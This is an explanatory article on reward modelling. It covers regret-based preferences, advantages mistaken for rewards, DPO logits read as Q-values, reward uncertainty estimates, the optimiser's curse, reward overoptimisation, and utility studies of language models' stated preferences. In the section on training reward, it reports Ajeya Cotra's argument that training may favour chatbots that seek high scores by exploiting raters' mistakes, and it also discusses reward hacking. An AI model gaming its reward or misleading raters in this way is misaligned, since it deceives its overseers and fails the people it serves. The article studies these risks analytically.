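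| | Reward so far | Expected total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | −2 | −2 − 8 = −10 | 0 |
| Robot B | −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | 4 |

The expected total is the reward so far plus the best return still available at the end of the clip. Regret is the best return available at the start minus this expected total. Robot A can still achieve the best return it had available at the start, while Robot B could have finished with a return of −2 and can now get −6 at best. The two are equal by reward so far, but B is better by expected total and A is better by regret.

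Standard methods for learning rewards from clips of behaviour assume that people compare the reward accumulated in each clip. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people usually come closer to comparing regret, though they don't claim that everyone does. They cite their own 2022 study, in which a model based on regret assigned a higher probability to a set of human preferences than a model based on accumulated reward did. To compare regret, an evaluator must know how well the best available action would have turned out, which is easy when comparing two robots on a grid but not when comparing two legal strategies.

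Regret also treats luck differently from hindsight feedback. If a robot buys a bad lottery ticket and wins, an evaluator who judges by results will approve, while one who judges by regret will still consider the purchase a mistake. When chance plays no part, reward so far and regret give the same ranking of two clips that start in the same place and run to the end, so the choice between them matters most for unfinished behaviour, such as one reply in a longer conversation.

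### Mistaking advantage for reward

The advantage of an action is its expected return minus that of the best available action, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In the robot example, a step towards the charging point has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. If people compare clips by regret, a network trained in the usual way on their choices learns advantages, though its developers think it has learned rewards.

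Knox and colleagues show that this mistake is harmless if the advantages are exactly right. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0, so the best possible future is always worth 0. A learner that looks ahead therefore picks the same actions as one that takes the highest advantage, whatever the discount factor. In their simulations, Q-learning even learned faster from advantages than from the true rewards, because an advantage shows immediately whether an action was optimal.

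However, the values learned from such rewards reflect the program's expected future mistakes rather than how well things will go. In a game with a reward of 1 for winning, they equal the program's chance of winning minus the best achievable chance. A nearly lost position with a best achievable chance of 0.1 gets a value of 0 if the program will play it perfectly, while a position with a best achievable chance of 0.9 gets −0.05 if the program will play it slightly badly and have only a 0.85 chance of winning.

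Learned advantages can also be off by a constant, because adding the same number to every step doesn't change how clips of equal length compare. If the robot's scores are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the charging point earns 1.5 and a step away earns −0.5. Going back and forth then earns 1 every two steps, so the robot earns more by never arriving. If the constant is negative, a system may instead try to finish too soon. In 1,080 runs on small simulated grids, Knox and colleagues found that treating advantages as rewards changed performance in 75. In 73 of these, they could predict whether it would help or hurt from the highest total available in a loop and whether the best policy ends the task. They recommend that the clips people compare include steps after the end of a task, with a reward of 0. This moved the best action's score closer to 0 but didn't fully solve the problem.

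### Counting the future twice

An evaluator who judges each step by its expected total creates a different problem, because every score already includes the expected results of later steps. Suppose an agent can save a customer £12 by booking a hotel immediately. Alternatively, it can look for a discount code, which saves nothing in itself, and then use the code to save £10, but by then the £12 offer has gone.

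| | Saving at each step | Expected total at each step | Advantage of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book immediately | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Find a code, then book | 0, then 10 | 10, then 10 | −2, then 0 |

Finding the code scores 10 because it will lead to a £10 saving, and then booking scores 10 because it delivers that saving. If a developer treats these scores as rewards and adds them up, the same £10 counts twice, so the slower route gets 20 and beats the immediate booking's 12, although it saves the customer £2 less. The agent would have chosen correctly by taking the highest-scoring action at each point, since 12 is more than 10. Adding up advantages also gives the right answer, with 0 for the immediate booking and −2 for the slower route, because each advantage subtracts the value the agent already had before the step.

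The same question arises when developers train chatbots for conversations. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual method learns a score for single replies, then trains the chatbot as if each reply ended the conversation. If the score is a reward, the method leaves out everything that happens later, so a tutor's clarifying question would look useless if its benefit came two replies later. If the score is an advantage, the method is correct, since the rater has already taken the later benefit into account. Developers who want to add up scores across a conversation therefore need to know which they have. In either case, any future benefit included in the score is what the rater expects, and she may be wrong.

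### Reading a language model as a Q-function

DPO uses no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, find a score to interpret in the chatbot itself. Before choosing a word, a language model gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, apart from their unit, the logits are the action values Q of an optimal policy for some reward, under the KL-penalised objective that RLHF uses. This is true of any language model, even one never trained on preferences, so the result alone doesn't show that the reward reflects what people want. DPO connects the two by adjusting the logits until the implied rewards fit the comparisons.

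The implied reward becomes visible when we compare the trained policy π with the reference policy π_ref. For a word a that takes the text from s to s′, the optimal policy satisfies

β·log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where r is the reward for the word, β is the strength of the penalty, and V* is the value under the penalty, with V* equal to 0 once the answer is complete. The left-hand side is therefore the reward plus the change in value, much like an advantage.

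In the earlier example, the reference policy writes an answer scored 10 one time in ten and otherwise an answer scored 0. With β equal to 1, the value at the start is 7.7. Suppose the good answer has two words, and the reference policy writes the first word 20% of the time and follows it with the right second word 50% of the time. After the first word, the value is 9.3. The log-ratio is 9.3 − 7.7 = 1.6 for the first word and 10 − 9.3 = 0.7 for the second. These add up to 2.3, the log-ratio given earlier for the whole answer. The intermediate value of 9.3 cancels out in the sum, so adding log-ratios doesn't count the future twice. Rafailov and colleagues use this cancellation to derive the DPO loss, where the starting value also cancels because both answers in a comparison begin with the same prompt.

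Reading a single logit as an expected result is riskier, because adding 5 to all the logits at one point in a text leaves the probabilities unchanged. A word with a logit of 12 at one point is therefore not necessarily more promising than a word with a logit of 8 at another. Even V* is not a plain average, since it includes the KL penalty.

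## Uncertainty about the score and the effect of choosing the highest

A single score doesn't show how much to rely on it. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2 to a letter apologizing to a friend. The friend may or may not forgive the writer. Raters may disagree about the letter, because some like a formal apology and others find it cold. The developers may also have collected so few comparisons of apologies that the score is little better than a guess. More comparisons would reduce only this last uncertainty.

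Researchers call uncertainty from limited data epistemic and the rest aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the epistemic part, separates the two with a standard formula. Take a pair of answers, and let p be the chance that a rater prefers the first, according to one of the many reward models that fit the data. Then

variance of the rater's choice = variance of p across the models + average of p·(1 − p)

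If every model gives a p of 0.5, the two terms are 0 and 0.25, and more data won't help because raters are split. If half the models give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. Both cases have an average p of 0.5 and a total variance of 0.25, so a single prediction isn't enough to distinguish them. The second term also doesn't show whether raters have different tastes or are all unsure how the friend will react.

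### Estimating what a reward model hasn't learned

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models with different random starting points and see how much they disagree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. They then measured how much the ten scores for the same answer varied, and how much the gap between the better and the worse answer varied. These are the median variances on the four parts of RewardBench, with scores on a scale from 1 to 20:

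| | Score of the better answer | Gap between the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, but much of this variance has no consequences because only the gaps between answers to the same prompt matter. A developer who penalised answers for variance in their absolute scores would mostly be penalising an arbitrary constant. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* therefore include a training penalty that keeps scores centred near zero.

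How certain we can be about the order of two answers depends on both the average gap between their scores and the variance of that gap. A variance of 1.38 leaves little doubt about the order if the average gap is 6, but a variance of 0.24 leaves a lot of doubt if the average gap is 0.2.

Training ten full models is expensive, and *RewardUQ* compares cheaper methods. One trains several small output layers on top of a single language model, and another trains several sets of add-on weights. A third, called dropout, switches off random parts of the network on each run and records how much the score moves. The Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer and updates it on the comparisons. Its uncertainty about an answer is

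u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where z lists the features that the network extracts from the answer, and H records how much the training pairs differed in those features. Suppose H starts at 1 for each feature, and 99 training pairs differed by one unit in formality but none differed in humour. H is then 100 for formality and 1 for humour, so one unit of formality contributes an uncertainty of 0.1 and one unit of humour contributes 1. If the network has no feature for whether medical advice is true, the method can't register any uncertainty about it.

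The comparison covered models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three sets of training data. Its main measure goes up for confident correct predictions and down for confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the predicted ranges for the two scores don't overlap. The Bayesian method came first in most settings, but training several output layers worked better on one of the datasets. The choice of starting model often mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the study attributes to overconfidence. The study didn't use the estimates to train a chatbot, so it can't show whether they stay reliable on the unusual answers that training produces.

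In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed PURM, a method that needs only one model. Like distributional preference learning, it gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation, and it predicts raters' choices by averaging the Bradley-Terry formula over the possible scores. In one test, the researchers reversed different shares of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should, because fully reversed labels don't contradict one another. In another test, its uncertainty was higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. The uncertainty of an ensemble of five reward models barely changed in either test.

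If the aim is to measure ignorance, the ensemble's result on reversed labels isn't a fault, because models trained on the same contradictory labels should agree that the labels conflict. *RewardUQ* accordingly classes methods like PURM as estimating noise. The ensemble's result on unfamiliar material is more worrying. Agreement among its members also doesn't show that they are accurate. The better answer got the higher average score 96% of the time on ordinary chat, but only 50% of the time on hard chat, which is no better than guessing.

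PURM's measure of uncertainty treats an extreme score as more certain than an ordinary one, even when the extreme score has a much wider spread. It defines an answer's uncertainty as the average overlap between its score distribution and those of other answers, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. If the other answers all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a new answer with the same mean and standard deviation has an uncertainty of 1. An answer with a mean of 4 has an uncertainty of 0.14 if its standard deviation is 1, and 0.52 if its standard deviation is 3.

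### The optimiser's curse

Q-learning's targets tend to be too high because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually highest partly by luck. For the same reason, when a chatbot writes ten drafts and sends the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures, but this gap still shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

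An unbiased score is one that averages 1.5 among answers truly worth 1.5. Someone reading a score of 3 needs to know something else, namely how much answers that score 3 are worth on average. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across answers, and each score adds an independent error with a variance of 1, with normal distributions for both. Bayes' rule then gives

E[true value | score] = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)] × (score − prior mean)

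For a score of 3, this is 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, which statisticians call a posterior mean. It is lower than 3 because good answers with lucky errors greatly outnumber truly exceptional ones. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which also estimates the prior.

With ten drafts, the highest score averages 2.18, but the draft that earns it is worth only 1.09 on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the overstatement:

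(1 − h²)·σ·κ

Here h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average highest value among as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For ten drafts this is 0.5 × 1.41 × 1.54 = 1.09. A threshold can cause the same problem with just one candidate. Suppose a change to a system lowers its performance by 1, and the test has a standard error of 1. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and in those cases it appears to raise performance by 0.53 on average.

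A correct posterior mean is still correct after selection. It is an answer's expected true value given all the data. The data also determine which answer gets picked, so learning that an answer was picked adds no information and doesn't change its expected true value. This holds for any rule that picks answers using only the data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this fact in a proof about reward models. With ten drafts, the highest posterior mean (the halved score) averages 1.09, and so does the true value of the chosen draft. The raw score's errors average to zero before selection, but the highest raw score is on average above the chosen draft's true value.

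Correcting the estimate may not change the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimated value from the loss due to picking the wrong option. Halving every score removes the first error but leaves the same draft on top. The correction can still change the decision if there is an alternative of known value. If a person could write a letter worth 2, the draft scoring 3 looks better than that letter before the correction but worse after it, when its score is 1.5. The correction can also change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with a noise variance of 4 corresponds to an expected value of 0.6, while a score of 2 with a noise variance of 1 corresponds to 1.

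### When the correction fails

Halving the score is accurate only if the assumptions behind it hold. If the true values have a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, an answer scoring 3 has a true value of 0.6 on average, but halving the score gives an estimate of 1.5. Disagreement within an ensemble can help estimate the noise variance, but it doesn't reflect errors that all the members share.

Systematic errors can also cause disappointment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts that outcomes improve in proportion to the amount of a treatment. The model is accurate and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, but choosing its highest prediction means giving the maximum amount, where the actual benefit is zero. The error comes from the model's wrong shape, and it matters most at that maximum.

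Halving the score also gives wrong estimates when a few errors are very large. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of answers and 10 for the rest, with the same prior as before. A score of 3 still implies an expected value of about 1.5, and so does a score of 5. But a score of 8 almost certainly contains one of the rare large errors, so its expected value is only 0.08, while halving it gives 4.

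Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as a system picks the highest-scoring answer from ever larger samples. They assume that true values have a minimum and a maximum, and that errors in the scores don't depend on the true values. With normally distributed errors, the average true value of the chosen answer approaches the best possible. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat fatter tails, it levels off below the best. For example, if half the answers are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and the scale of the errors is 1, it approaches 0.73. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of a high true value. The average in this example then falls back to 0.5, the same as for a randomly chosen answer.

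The result can be even worse if bad answers have noisier scores than good ones, because then the highest scores go mostly to bad answers. In one simulation, picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than picking at random, even when the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly. That accuracy is an average over all answers, but the highest-scoring of 64 answers is in the top 1% of scores about half the time.

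### Reward overoptimisation

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this decline for reward models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward first rose with roughly the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, then fell. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appears in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling.

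If the reward model's score were a correct posterior mean, the gold reward could not fall like this on average. A looser limit on divergence gives the chatbot more options, so the highest average score it can reach never falls, and the gold reward would match that score on average. The fall is therefore evidence that the score is not the expected gold reward of the answers the chatbot now gives.

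The true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly in a small example. The true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 when the score overrates some rare, poor outputs, but it falls from the start when the score overrates an output that is already common. The largest overestimate is 0.9 in both cases, so its size alone doesn't determine whether the true reward rises first.

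In the PURM experiments of 2025, a chatbot trained with a standard reward model did best after 640 steps, when an AI judge preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 49.1% of the time. Its performance then declined. Subtracting PURM's uncertainty estimate from the reward delayed the peak to step 960 and raised it to 54.7%, but a penalty five times as large prevented the chatbot from learning a stable strategy. Three ways of combining five reward models delayed the peak to step 896, with peaks of only 47.0% to 50.3%. Because PURM's measure penalises extreme scores less than ordinary ones, its gain may not come from avoiding answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

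Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each one, they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold reward at any sample size. With M comparisons, it was close to

a + b·√(log M)

for constants a and b. For the smallest reward model, this curve fitted hardly better than one based on log M, but for the larger ones the difference was statistically significant. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. According to the formula, going from 600 to 1,200 comparisons raises the peak more than going from 300,000 to 600,000. Their theory also suggests that the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The researchers haven't yet tested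 the formula with human preferences.

A reward model's scores for the answers it picks are a poor measure of their quality. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the answer they scored highest from up to 405. The standard Bradley-Terry model gave its picks the highest scores of the three, but the gold model rated those picks lowest.

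Overoptimisation isn't inevitable at the sample sizes people use. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing programs. One reward model chose most accurately from two answers and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. Three others did worse than random selection even with two answers, and ended 7.6 to 17.1 points down. Limiting the sample size, with the limit chosen on half of the data, improved accuracy on the other half by an average of about 9 points across the six combinations. These results don't establish what happens with more than 32 answers, because a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until samples reach about a thousand.

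### Correcting an estimate and adding caution

Computing a posterior mean lowers high scores and raises low ones, while subtracting an uncertainty penalty lowers both. If the prior mean is 0 and the prior and noise variances are both 1, scores of 3 and −3 have posterior means of 1.5 and −1.5. Subtracting a penalty of 1 gives 2 and −4 instead. Unlike a posterior mean, a penalised score is generally not an expected value.

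Suppose one answer has a posterior mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and another has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean gives 0.8 and 1.1, which favors the second answer, although the first is worth more on average. If the numbers are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, they already include the person's attitude to risk, and subtracting a further penalty counts that attitude twice. Over thousands of such choices with independent errors, a person who subtracts the penalty will almost certainly end up worse off than one who chooses the higher mean.

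But this argument assumes that the posterior means are correct, and developers of reward models rarely know the prior or the error distribution well enough to ensure that. Penalties can also help by making up for a missing correction. For example, the score of 3 with a noise variance of 4 should rank below the score of 2 with a noise variance of 1, and a penalty for variance can produce that order without any aversion to risk. So when a penalty improves results, the reason may be that the original scores weren't expected values, rather than that caution was worth a sacrifice in expected value.

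Banerjee and colleagues define risk as the chance that training leaves a chatbot no better than it was before. In a simulation with three possible answers, ignoring the variance of the scores led to a worse result 39% of the time, and taking it into account reduced this to 0.15%. If errors are independent, their rule changes each answer's probability in proportion to its score minus a baseline, divided by the variance of that score. An answer 2 points above the baseline with a variance of 4 gains as much as one 0.5 points above it with a variance of 1. They prove that their rule minimises risk among a broad class of rules when the changes are small and the errors are normally distributed.

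The simulation used known variances, which real developers would have to estimate. The chance of doing worse also doesn't reflect the size of the possible gains and losses. A change with a 10% chance of losing 1 and a 90% chance of gaining 10 is riskier by this definition than one with a 1% chance of losing 1 and a 99% chance of gaining 0.1. Yet the first change has an expected gain 100 times as large. Minimising risk makes sense for a developer who must not release a worse chatbot, but not for one choosing between experiments that are easy to undo.

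Another cautious approach is to limit regret. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares the chosen policy with the best one available under each plausible reward. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 1 for certain, and a new one is worth either 0.8 or 5. A rule based only on the worst case keeps the familiar answer, because 1 is more than 0.8. But keeping it could forgo 4, while switching could lose at most 0.2, so a rule that limits regret picks the new answer. Neither rule needs a probability for the 5, which is useful when nobody can supply one, but without probabilities neither rule's score is an expected desirability.

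## Whether language models' own preferences behave like expected utilities

After training, a chatbot no longer receives reward scores, and it doesn't necessarily aim for high ones. But if we describe two events and ask which it would prefer, it will usually pick one. Its choices may fit a utility function, which would be separate from the reward used in training.

### Training reward and a model's own aims

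In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of the systems it trains. When developers train a chatbot, the reward determines how much more or less likely each answer becomes, but the chatbot normally never receives the reward as input. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the answer, and the system need not represent reward or seek it.

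Suppose a reward model gives high scores to warm letters of apology. Training might produce a chatbot that favours warm wording, one that tries to repair friendships, or one that tries to get high scores. If all three write the same letters during training, they receive the same rewards, so we can't tell from the scores which one we have. We would see the difference only later, for example when a blunt letter would repair the friendship better.

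Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, argued in the same year that training may favour the chatbot that seeks high scores, because it will exploit raters' mistakes. A chatbot that tries to repair friendships will sometimes write the blunt letter and lose points. Turner's argument is also weaker for systems that plan. For example, a chess engine that searches for positions with a high estimated value is designed to pursue that value.

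Neither point shows that a given chatbot seeks reward, so we have to examine the chatbot itself. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also warns against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values, and it measures those values by asking models to choose between outcomes.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The study used 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question paired two descriptions, and the model had to answer A or B to indicate which state of the world it would prefer. Here, a model "prefers" an outcome if it picks that outcome more often than the other.

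Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, asking each question 10 times in each order. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to choose about 9,000, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in utility or had appeared in few comparisons. They then gave each outcome a normal distribution of utilities, using the same formula as the mean-and-variance reward models described earlier, and took the mean as the outcome's utility.

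GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on new pairs, while the same method predicted 50.3% of random answers. Across 20 responses to each question, GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer 90.3% of the time on average. Random answering would score 58.7%, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. Circular preferences occurred in about 2.5% of the triples sampled from GPT-4o. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, generally had more coherent preferences.

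These results show that the choices of capable models aren't arbitrary, but many of the comparisons are easy. For example, the 500 events include receiving a kayak and an asteroid impact that causes global devastation, and almost any sensible ranking puts the impact lower. A good ranking also isn't enough to predict how a model will choose between gambles.

### Comparing lotteries with their outcomes

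Mazeika and colleagues also offered the model lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other options, and compared that estimate with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

The method doesn't force a lottery's fitted utility to equal the average utility of its outcomes. Suppose a model picks a laptop over a mug 98% of the time. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the laptop's utility is 2 higher than the mug's. Suppose the model is also offered a coin toss that gives it one or the other. If it picks the laptop over the toss 84% of the time and the toss over the mug 84% of the time, the toss's utility is exactly halfway between the other two. If those figures are instead 69% and 93%, the toss's utility is only 0.5 below the laptop's, and so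 0.5 above the average of the laptop's and the mug's. The fitted utilities reproduce both sets of choices perfectly, but only the first set has the expected utility property.

Agreement would therefore show something new about a model, that a scale based on how often it picks one sure outcome over another also predicts which gambles it takes. Human raters' comparisons don't guarantee this.

The average absolute error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87 across models. The plot of the errors covers a range from 0.3 to 1.0, while the utilities run from about −3 to 3. Whether an error of 0.3 is small depends on how far apart the utilities of the lottery's outcomes are. It is minor for a coin toss between outcomes whose utilities are 3 apart, but if they are only 0.6 apart, a model that valued the toss as highly as its better outcome would also be off by 0.3.

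Part of the trend may also come from models answering more consistently. If a model answers almost at random, the utilities estimated from its answers are noisy for both lotteries and outcomes, so a lottery's utility will differ from the expected utility of its outcomes. As its answers become more consistent, this error can shrink even if the model treats gambles the same way as before.

We could learn more by comparing expected utility with other rules that a model might follow, such as valuing a gamble at its average payout. Suppose a model's utility for money rises with the logarithm of the amount, a curve that Mazeika and colleagues found often fits quantities of other goods well. An even chance of $1,000 or $10 then has the same expected utility as a certain $100, but its average payout is $505. If the model picks a certain $300 over this gamble, its choice fits expected utility but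 not the average-payout rule. If the gamble were between $100 and $110, the two rules would be almost impossible to tell apart.

### Implied probabilities and means to an end

Some descriptions are gambles even though they don't mention probabilities. For example, any of several candidates could make "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" true. By Jeffrey's formula, its desirability is the average desirability of each candidate winning, weighted by that candidate's chance of winning if a Democrat wins. Mazeika and colleagues found that the error for such implied lotteries was also lower in more capable models (correlation −0.68). They take this as a sign that models do more than plug stated probabilities into a formula.

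The result of this test depends heavily on the probabilities used as weights. Suppose two candidates have utilities of 1 and −1, and the event that one of them wins has a utility of 0.2. The model is then consistent if it gives the first candidate a 60% chance of being the winner. An experimenter who assumes 50% will record an error of 0.2 even though the model is consistent. Inferring the probability from the event's utility can't test consistency, because some probability will fit any utility between −1 and 1. The probabilities have to come from another source, such as the model's separate forecasts.

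Another experiment tested whether models rate situations by what they lead to, as a value function does. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up promoted or burnt out. He is promoted 70% of the time if he works hard and 20% of the time if he doesn't. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burnout −1, working hard should have a utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard should have a utility of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

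The researchers measured how closely a value function could match the utilities of all four situations. The mismatch was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.56. With unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the mismatch was larger and didn't shrink with capability.

We would expect this pattern if models value hard work for its results, but also if they rate it highly because people usually write about it with approval. We could distinguish these explanations by telling the model about a firm that promotes only people who never ask to be promoted, and checking whether its preference between Bob's options reverses.

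Choices about delayed money fit a standard value function less well. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums after 1 to 60 months, and worked out how much each delay reduced the value of money. For GPT-4o, a hyperbolic curve fitted its choices much better than the exponential curve that a constant discount factor produces.

Suppose a language model divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1n when it is delayed by n months. Then $1,080 in one month is worth $982 now, so the model prefers $1,000 immediately. But $1,080 in 13 months is worth $470 and $1,000 in 12 months is worth $455, so it prefers to wait the extra month. With a constant discount factor, adding a year to both delays could never reverse the choice. A model could therefore satisfy the expected utility property for gambles but not value delayed rewards as an ordinary value function does.

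### Order, wording and action

Models sometimes choose the same letter regardless of which option it stands for. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering A when it has to choose. They average over both orders, counting such cases as 50–50 splits, and the fitted utilities then predict choices better.

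That explanation is plausible, but it is a problem for a scale derived from random errors. Suppose a model always answers A when the gap between two options is below some threshold, and otherwise picks the better option. Averaged over both orders, the better option's share is 50% in every pair with a small gap and 100% in every other pair, so we can't tell from any single pair how large its gap is. The fitted distances then depend on the pattern across many pairs and on a noise curve that doesn't describe how the model chooses.

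The scale matters most for the study's best-known result, which is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers obtained such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

If two goods have the same *a*, their exchange rate is exp(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference between their values of *b*. When *a* is 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, so a small difference in utility can look like an enormous moral bias. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. A model that regards all lives as equal also cannot indicate this when it must choose one of two answers.

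*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives a more general reason for caution. They found that language models' answers to questions about cultural values changed considerably with how the questions were formatted, so small choices of method could determine a study's conclusion.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the questions they gave to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the questions, replaced A and B with other labels, and put long records of software work before the questions. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across these versions.

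This is good evidence that the broad ranking is stable, but weaker evidence about exchange rates. Suppose utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording shifts each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The old and new utilities still correlate at about 0.96. Yet if a is 0.2, a shift of 0.3 in one good's curve changes its exchange rates by a factor of 4.5.

A model's choice also depends on its beliefs about the world. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that believes someone has already cured cancer may assign little utility to the news that cancer has been cured. They found little such distortion in practice, but it makes comparisons between models less exact.

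It is also unclear whether these utilities guide what models do. In one test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the painting with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, so the utilities don't depend entirely on the A-or-B format. But a model gives up nothing by naming a painting. The evidence would be stronger if an agent spent a limited budget or gave up part of its task for the sake of an outcome.

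Another possible test is to change a model's utilities and see whether its behaviour changes with them. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers to open questions matched the option with the highest utility 36.6% of the time before this training, and 30.0% of the time afterwards, using the new utilities. It is encouraging that the match mostly persisted, but the most informative questions are those where the old and new utilities rank different answers highest. If the open answers change on those questions, the stated preferences and the behaviour probably have a common source.

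### Value signals inside models

Researchers can also look for value inside a network with a probe, a small model trained to predict something from the network's activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities. The probes predicted Llama-3.2-1B's choices hardly better than chance, but they predicted Llama-3.3-70B's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. The larger model's activations therefore contain information about which outcomes it will pick, though a probe alone can't show that the model uses this information.

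Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to a critic. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. They call these remaining neurons value neurons.

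Each method's score is the chance that it gives a higher prediction to a question the model answers correctly than to one it answers wrongly, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. A linear probe of all the neurons scored 0.60, question length 0.62, and the model's stated confidence 0.52. The comparison favours value neurons somewhat, because their score comes from whichever degree of pruning worked best. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than value neurons on both sets. At the end of the answer, value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

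To see whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and tested a seven-billion-parameter model on MATH500. These are the averages over four layers:

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons found by a probe for the next word | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
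| Neurons chosen by a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

Removing value neurons from one of these layers lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, but barely changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward.

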